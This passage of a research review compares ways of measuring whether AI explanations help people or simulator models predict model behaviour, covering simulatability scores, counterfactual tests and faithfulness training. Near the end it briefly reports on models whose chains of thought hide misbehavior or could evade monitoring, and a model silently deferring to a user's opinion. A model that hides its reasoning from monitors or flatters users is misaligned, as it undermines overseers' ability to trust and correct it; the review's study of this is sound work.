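| LRP, single words | −0.03 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.13 | 0.51 | −0.11 |
| Random phrases | −0.12 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

*Average scores for scientific abstracts, for five of the nine methods, from Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni. LRP traces the output back through the network to find the words that contributed to it.*

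LIME was best for guessing the model's class but almost useless for the other two tasks, where LRP with phrases came first. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that LIME did poorly on the third task because it found convincing evidence both for and against an uncertain prediction, which left people undecided. Only one person answered each question about the abstracts, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. On the Amazon reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlights at revealing the worse model.

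Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni computed no automatic scores of their own, but they chose LRP partly because it had done very well in automatic tests elsewhere. When people had to guess which class the model had predicted, single words from LRP scored slightly below random phrases. Phrases from LRP did much better, perhaps because they gave people some context. A test that deletes words can't measure this benefit, since the model can work without readable phrases. The human tasks also rank the methods differently, so no single automatic score could agree with all of them.

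### Ratings of counterfactual explanations

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with people's ratings. A counterfactual explanation shows a changed version of the input that would have received a different prediction, such as the same mushroom with a different smell, which the model would have classified as edible. The study used 85 of these explanations, from models that classified mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease, and 167 people each rated twelve of them for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. Participants did not predict the models' outputs, and in other studies ratings have been a poor guide to how accurately people do so.

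The seven automatic scores measure things such as how many attributes the explanation changes and how close the changed record is to real ones. None of them involves deleting words. Over all 85 explanations, the only score that correlated significantly with the average rating, at 0.31, was the one that compares how close the changed record is to real examples of its new class and of other classes. The other correlations were between -0.1 and 0.1.

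The signs of the correlations also varied by dataset. For mushrooms, several scores that rise with the number or size of the changes correlated negatively with the ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity levels, most correlations were positive. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity levels. But on their rating scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no". Unless they reversed the scale before the analysis, people preferred more comprehensive changes for mushrooms and small ones for obesity levels.

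Combining the scores didn't help. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven scores with several kinds of statistical model, and the predicted ratings were usually less accurate than always guessing the average rating. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, though, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. The result is decent evidence that none of these scores can replace people's ratings, but it doesn't rule out a modest relationship.

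### Rationales selected by language models

Deletion scores don't fit written explanations well, because the reasons given may not appear in the input. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) covers seven automatic measures for language models. Four alter the chain of thought by cutting it short, adding mistakes, paraphrasing it or replacing it with filler. Another checks whether a simulator can predict the model's output using the explanation.

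Researchers can still use deletion if they ask a language model to pick words from the input. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) had four open-weight models classify texts and then select the words that supported their answers. People took part only as annotators, marking the words they thought supported the correct label.

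On short English film reviews, agreement between the models' selections and the human ones was mostly moderate, with a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6. Agreement was lower and more variable on news articles that might contain evidence of forced labor (0.12 to 0.48) and on claims about climate change (0.12 to 0.24).

To test faithfulness on the reviews and articles, Brandl and Eberle masked the selected words one after another and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. Overall, the models' own selections did at least as well as the human ones, especially for the first 10% of words. But the researchers had ordered the words by how much masking each one hurt the model. Masking the models' selections in random order had a weaker effect. The steep initial drop therefore shows that a selection contained some influential words, but it doesn't show that the model could identify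 which ones they were.

Methods that calculate each word's importance from inside the network often gave high scores to formatting, such as the marker for the beginning of the text. Brandl and Eberle explain that the models need these markers for processing. Highlighting such a marker could be accurate, but it wouldn't help anyone predict what the model will do with the next article.

The masking results also don't show whether people could use the models' selections to predict the models' answers, because the annotators never tried to predict them. For the reviews and articles, the researchers requested rationales only when the model had answered correctly, so the comparison left out mistakes, which are the hardest outputs for people to predict.

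## Can a language model stand in for the human in a simulation test?

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a language model, T5-Base, as the simulator so that they wouldn't need people for every prediction. They then checked a sample of its work by hand, which took 1,800 responses even though it covered less than 1% of their data.

The models that Hase and colleagues wanted to explain answered commonsense questions, or decided whether one sentence follows from another, and wrote an explanation each time. The researchers trained the simulator to predict these models' answers rather than the correct ones. During training they randomly hid either the question or the explanation, so the finished simulator could predict from the question alone, the explanation alone, or both.

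### Explanations that give the answer away

In this test, the simulator reads an explanation of the answer it has to predict. For a question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, the model's explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". A reader can pick "exhaustion" from the list of choices without understanding the model.

Hase and colleagues count an explanation as leaking if the simulator can predict the model's answer from the explanation alone. Discarding such explanations would leave little to test, since they estimate that about 85% of human-written explanations leak on the commonsense questions and 97% on the sentence pairs. Instead, they measure the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations. For each item i,

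gainᵢ = [simulator is right with question and explanation] − [simulator is right with question alone]

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 otherwise. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score, or LAS, gives the two groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ × (average gain on leaking items + average gain on non-leaking items)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. On those 80 items, the explanations raise the number of correct predictions from 60 to 76, a gain of 20 percentage points. On the other 20 items, they lower it from 12 to 10, a loss of 10 percentage points. The ordinary gain over all 100 items is 86 − 72 = 14 points, but LAS averages the two groups' gains equally, which gives (20 − 10) / 2 = 5 points.

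The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On the commonsense questions, the simulator was right 92.3% of the time with explanations from a model that explained its answer after choosing it, and 90.1% of the time with explanations written by people. But the model's explanations had a LAS of −1.3, compared with 14.7 for the human ones.

LAS still gives some credit for leakage. On a leaking item, the simulator can usually get the answer from the explanation, so the gain in that group is close to the share of items it had got wrong from the question alone. An explanation that only repeated the answer would produce the same gain. If every explanation leaked, there would be no non-leaking group to average with. If only a few didn't leak, those few would determine half the score. In the example above, one more correct prediction among the 20 non-leaking items would raise LAS by 2.5 points.

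### How well T5 matched three people

To check the simulator, three of the researchers made the same predictions for 600 items. Their judgments of which explanations leaked had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the simulator's, but the correlation for the gain on each item was only 0.29.

| Effect of the explanation on T5 | Misled the person | No change | Helped the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled T5 (85 items) | 23 | 56 | 6 |
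| No change (356 items) | 29 | 278 | 49 |
| Helped T5 (159 items) | 5 | 104 | 50 |

*Number of items on which an explanation changed a prediction from right to wrong or from wrong to right, from Hase and colleagues.*

Explanations that helped T5 also helped the person 31% of the time, compared with 12% for explanations that didn't help T5. T5's result is therefore informative about a person's, but it is a poor guide to whether any single explanation will help. People also noticed more leaks than T5 did. Given only the explanation, they could decode 87 of the 214 that T5 couldn't.

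Single right-or-wrong predictions are noisy, so averages might agree better, as they did for Nguyen's deletion scores. But this check covered explanations from only one model and from human annotators, so it can't show whether people would rank several models in the same order as T5. The conditions also differed, because T5 had trained on the model's answers while the researchers had no practice. People were better at predicting human answers, and T5 was better at predicting the model's, with an average difference of 12.8 points.

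Wiegreffe and colleagues automatically scored how well explanations support the correct answer, and these scores agreed with one researcher's ratings 82.5% of the time.

### What the simulator already knows

A simulator such as T5 has read a large amount of text before it sees any explanation, so it can often answer the question without help. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, tested how this affects simulatability scores. They used an "explanation" that simply restates the model's answer, because nothing could make the answer easier to predict. They then set three requirements, which they call axioms:

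1. The restated answer should score higher than any other explanation.
2. The score should stay about the same if the restated answer is reworded, and change if its meaning changes.
3. The score of the restated answer should not depend on how accurate the explained model is.

On the sentence pairs, restating the answer raised a pretrained simulator's accuracy by only 9.1 points, compared with 54.8 points for a simulator trained from scratch. The pretrained simulator presumably predicted most answers from the sentences alone, so it had little left to gain. Its gain also differed by 33 points between items the explained model got right and items it got wrong, while the gain of the simulator trained from scratch differed by about 2 points. Human users who know the correct answer pose the same problem.

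On both commonsense datasets, however, a pretrained simulator did better on the second requirement than one trained from scratch, largely because it was more sensitive to changes in the explanation's meaning. A simulator trained from scratch starts with no knowledge of language, so it may be less able to interpret the explanations it is supposed to test.

Chan and colleagues also ran a user study with five people and 50 commonsense questions. To keep people from using their own knowledge, they replaced every letter with the next one in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". Restating the model's answer raised people's accuracy by 71.6 points in this code and by 51.6 points in ordinary English. The results also varied much less in code.

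The code separates the explanation's contribution from the reader's knowledge, but a person can succeed by matching one meaningless string with another, and no real user is in that position. An explanation's usefulness depends partly on what its reader already knows, so a score that removes this knowledge does not measure usefulness. Chan and colleagues identify a deeper limitation, which is that the restated answer gets the highest score although it reveals almost nothing about the model's reasoning. They conclude that researchers should look beyond simulatability.

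### Seven thousand pairs of questions

Counterfactual simulation avoids the most direct kind of leakage, because the explanation is about one input and the prediction is about another. Mayne and colleagues used it to test 18 language models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models made yes-or-no decisions on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ only in age. The cases came from seven datasets on subjects including heart disease, income, employees who might quit, and moral dilemmas about cars.

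Five language models acted as simulators. Each saw the first case and the model's answer to it, then predicted the answer to the second case, once without the model's explanation and once with it. No people took part. To allow for simulators that are already accurate without explanations, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

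They call this *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG). If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, NSG is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, so the explanations removed a net 30% of the errors. The same 6-point rise from 0.60 would give 0.06 / 0.40 = 0.15.

Explanations improved the simulators' predictions for all 18 models, with each model's average NSG between 11% and 37%. For GPT-5.2, the simulators' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 35%. Across all models, the average NSG was 43% on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas. For one Gemma model, explanations of moral decisions made the simulators' predictions worse, with an NSG of −30%.

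Mayne and colleagues also call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators were wrong after seeing it. Across ten of the models, the share of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. Some of these cases may have been hard anyway, so the figures would be easier to interpret next to the share of cases on which all five were wrong without an explanation.

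The gains look different when split by simulator.

| Simulator | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | NSG | False changes without | False changes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 0.34 | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 0.33 | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 0.36 | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 0.24 | 21.0% | 13.2% |
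| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 0.23 | 17.2% | 11.8% |

*Results by simulator, from Mayne and colleagues, with NSG calculated from the two accuracies. The last two columns give how often the simulator predicted a different answer when the model's answer had stayed the same.*

The two simulators that were most accurate without explanations gained about 5 points, while the others gained 11 or 12. Normalizing narrows this gap but doesn't close it. The score therefore depends on the simulator as well as on the explanations.

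Without explanations, the simulators too often expected the second answer to differ from the first, and much of the benefit of explanations came from correcting this error. For gpt-oss-20b, explanations raised accuracy by 17.2 points on pairs where the answer stayed the same but by only 10.9 points overall, so they must have helped less, or even hurt, where the answer changed. The same pattern holds for the other four simulators.

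People may not start with gpt-oss-20b's mistaken expectation that the model's answer will change. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, many volunteers assumed that the model would give the same answer again. An explanation that mainly corrects the expectation of a change would help gpt-oss-20b a good deal but would do little for someone who didn't have that expectation.

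### Does the explanation have to come from the model itself?

A simulator might benefit from any sensible explanation of the first answer, whichever model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five families, it fell by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, and the confidence intervals all excluded zero.

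Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged self-knowledge. It is good evidence of a small advantage, but explanations from other models still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the benefit didn't depend on access to the explained model's own reasoning. A positive NSG is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it first seems, because a plausible account of why someone might give that answer, written without such access, would score nearly as well.

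*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar pattern with chains of thought. Reading Llama 3's chain of thought raised a simulator's accuracy at predicting Llama 3 by 24.0 points and its accuracy at predicting two other models by 18.2 points on average.

The self-knowledge advantage doesn't appear everywhere. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behavior. They trained each model on examples of its own behavior and, separately, on examples of the other's. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or may need more training data to appear when the behaviors are so varied.

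### When explanations give no help

Karvonen and colleagues also tested written explanations, using behavior that an investigator model had flagged as surprising in real conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 was explaining code that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). It got the function's range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, although the code showed the arithmetic. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma 3 made the error in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused it.

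The simulator judges whether a given edit would change the behavior. An edit counts as having an effect if it changes how often the behavior occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change is at most 15. The researchers leave out edits that fall in between. The edits without an effect are also plausible, because the investigator thought them worth trying.

Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models to explain such behavior and gave the explanations to five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The simulators predicted no better with the explanations than from the conversation alone. The researchers then trained the Qwen models on the investigators' findings to name causes and describe supporting experiments. The new explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. They helped the weaker simulators but made the stronger ones less accurate,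 because the stronger ones had already predicted well from the conversation alone and so had more correct answers that a wrong explanation could change.

This result seems to contradict the gains in Mayne and colleagues' study, perhaps because the tasks are very different. A patient record has a handful of named features, and the second patient differs in only one or two of them, so an explanation that mentions age and blood pressure is quite likely to address the change. A conversation has many more details that could matter, such as the order of a list or the name of a variable. The explanation has to identify the right one, and the researchers selected behavior whose cause wasn't obvious.

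In another of their examples, a Qwen model had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model always picked it, and the reason given in its chain of thought was that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to last place, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A simulator that relied on this ordinary-sounding reason would have predicted no change.

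Mayne and colleagues' average may not carry over to strange failures, because they tested explanations of fairly regular decisions. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately collected strange behavior, so their result doesn't show that explanations are useless in routine cases. Users need help with both, but a user who relies on explanations to catch unexpected failures has more reason to worry about Karvonen and colleagues' result.

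### Sentences, single words and chains of thought

The form of an explanation also affects how much it helps a simulator. Hong and Roth compared several forms on 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulator, GPT-5 mini, received a passage, a question, the model's answer and a second question about the same passage. It then predicted the model's answer to the second question, including whether the model would respond that the passage gave no answer.

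Some explanations came from a method that alters parts of the passage to find which ones most affect the model's answer. Hong and Roth used fixed phrases to turn its results into text, such as a statement that the model relied mainly on a certain sentence. Other explanations came from the model itself.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
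| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Influential sentence and words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Reason written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten fluently | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

*Change in the share of answers that the simulator predicted exactly, in percentage points, from Hong and Roth.*

A quoted sentence helped much more than a fluent paraphrase of the evidence, so readable prose didn't make the model easier to predict. Isolated words barely helped. The chain of thought helped most, including with a second simulator, DeepSeek-R1.

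The large gain from chains of thought may partly be leakage across questions. In one example of an improved prediction, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought states that the passage doesn't mention that office, which nearly reveals that the model will decline to answer. Two questions about one passage can overlap like this, but a fact about one patient seldom reveals the answer for another. On their records, Mayne and colleagues found the opposite ranking for Qwen 3 models, with explanations written for users helping more than the raw chains of thought, which were over five times as long.

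Hong and Roth say it is still an open question how closely a language model's predictions match a person's. Their ranking may therefore not hold for human readers. A person might find a fluent paraphrase easier to use, or give up halfway through a long chain of thought.

### Training explanations to be predictive

Researchers can also use a simulator's automatic scores to train the model that writes the explanations. Hase and colleagues tried this in 2020, rewarding explanations that helped T5 while penalizing leakage. With their more stable training method, only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant.

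Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had more success with much larger models. In one setting, they added a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer. The simulator read the model's chain of thought and predicted what the model would answer without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, the model rewrote its chain of thought until the simulator got it right, up to ten times. The researchers then trained the model on the successful versions.

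They scored the simulator on how well it detected the influence of hints:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognized)

A simulator that never predicts that a hint affected the answer scores zero, even if hints rarely do. Training raised this score by about 35 points. Before training, one model agreed with a user's opinion about a stolen donut without mentioning that opinion. After training, it wrote that it would otherwise have answered "Yes" but would adjust its response to the user's perspective.

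The gain was only about 2 points when the second question was a more general variation, such as one that asked about a different substance or replaced "most" with "least". The researchers chose variations on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the correct answer, so the simulator couldn't succeed just by answering correctly itself. On two of the four datasets, the model became easier to predict because its answers changed, not because its explanations became more informative.

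These gains also depended on the kind of hint. Training raised the score only from 53% to 57% for hints that argued *against* an answer, and improvements with hints didn't carry over to the general variations. A model can apparently learn to report one kind of influence without learning to explain itself more generally.

Training against a simulator could produce explanations that only a simulator understands, as seems to have happened in Treviso and Martins's work on sentence pairs. This seems unlikely for hints, since the confession about the donut is in plain English, but Hase and Potts tested only language models as simulators.

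Developers also test whether written reasoning reveals what a model is doing. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic wrote that it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". OpenAI's 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra measured something narrower, namely how much incriminating information about misbehavior the chain of thought contained. According to the system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, it contained less than in earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that such models could evade monitoring under adversarial conditions, a finding based largely on tests that instructed them to do so.

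Catching misbehavior in a chain of thought is different from predicting what the model would do with another input. A monitor can catch a model cheating if the model writes down its plan, even if the text doesn't indicate when the model would cheat again.

### How far a simulator resembles a user

Developers already use language models to monitor other models' reasoning. In that setting the language model isn't standing in for a human, so the simulator's own accuracy is what matters. The problem arises when researchers use the same figures to estimate what a human user would learn.

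A simulator may know more than the user. In Mayne and colleagues' test, GPT-5 mini predicted 78% of the decisions correctly without seeing explanations, and someone who knows little about heart disease or census incomes might start much lower. Explanations could help that person more than they help the model, because the person has more room to improve, or less, because the person might be less able to apply a medical reason to a new patient.

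Simulators also process every word without tiring, and don't have the trouble remembering explanations that some of Hase and Bansal's participants reported. A simulator's gain from an explanation may therefore be closer to a patient expert's than to an ordinary user's. This would fit the earlier study with volunteers, where explanations helped language models more than people.

Shared habits are harder to rule out. Two language models trained on similar text may connect a reason with an answer in the same way, even where a person wouldn't. Mayne and colleagues looked for favoritism within model families and found a slight sign of it only for Gemma. They also found that their five simulators ranked the 18 explained models similarly, with an agreement of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this agreement doesn't show that people would rank the models the same way, since all five simulators could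 share habits that people don't have.

A direct check would not need to be large. Suppose people's accuracy rose as much as the simulators' did for GPT-5.2, from p₁ = 0.725 to p₂ = 0.821. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 300

predictions with explanations and as many without. They would need more if each participant made several predictions, and about four times as many to detect a gain half that size.
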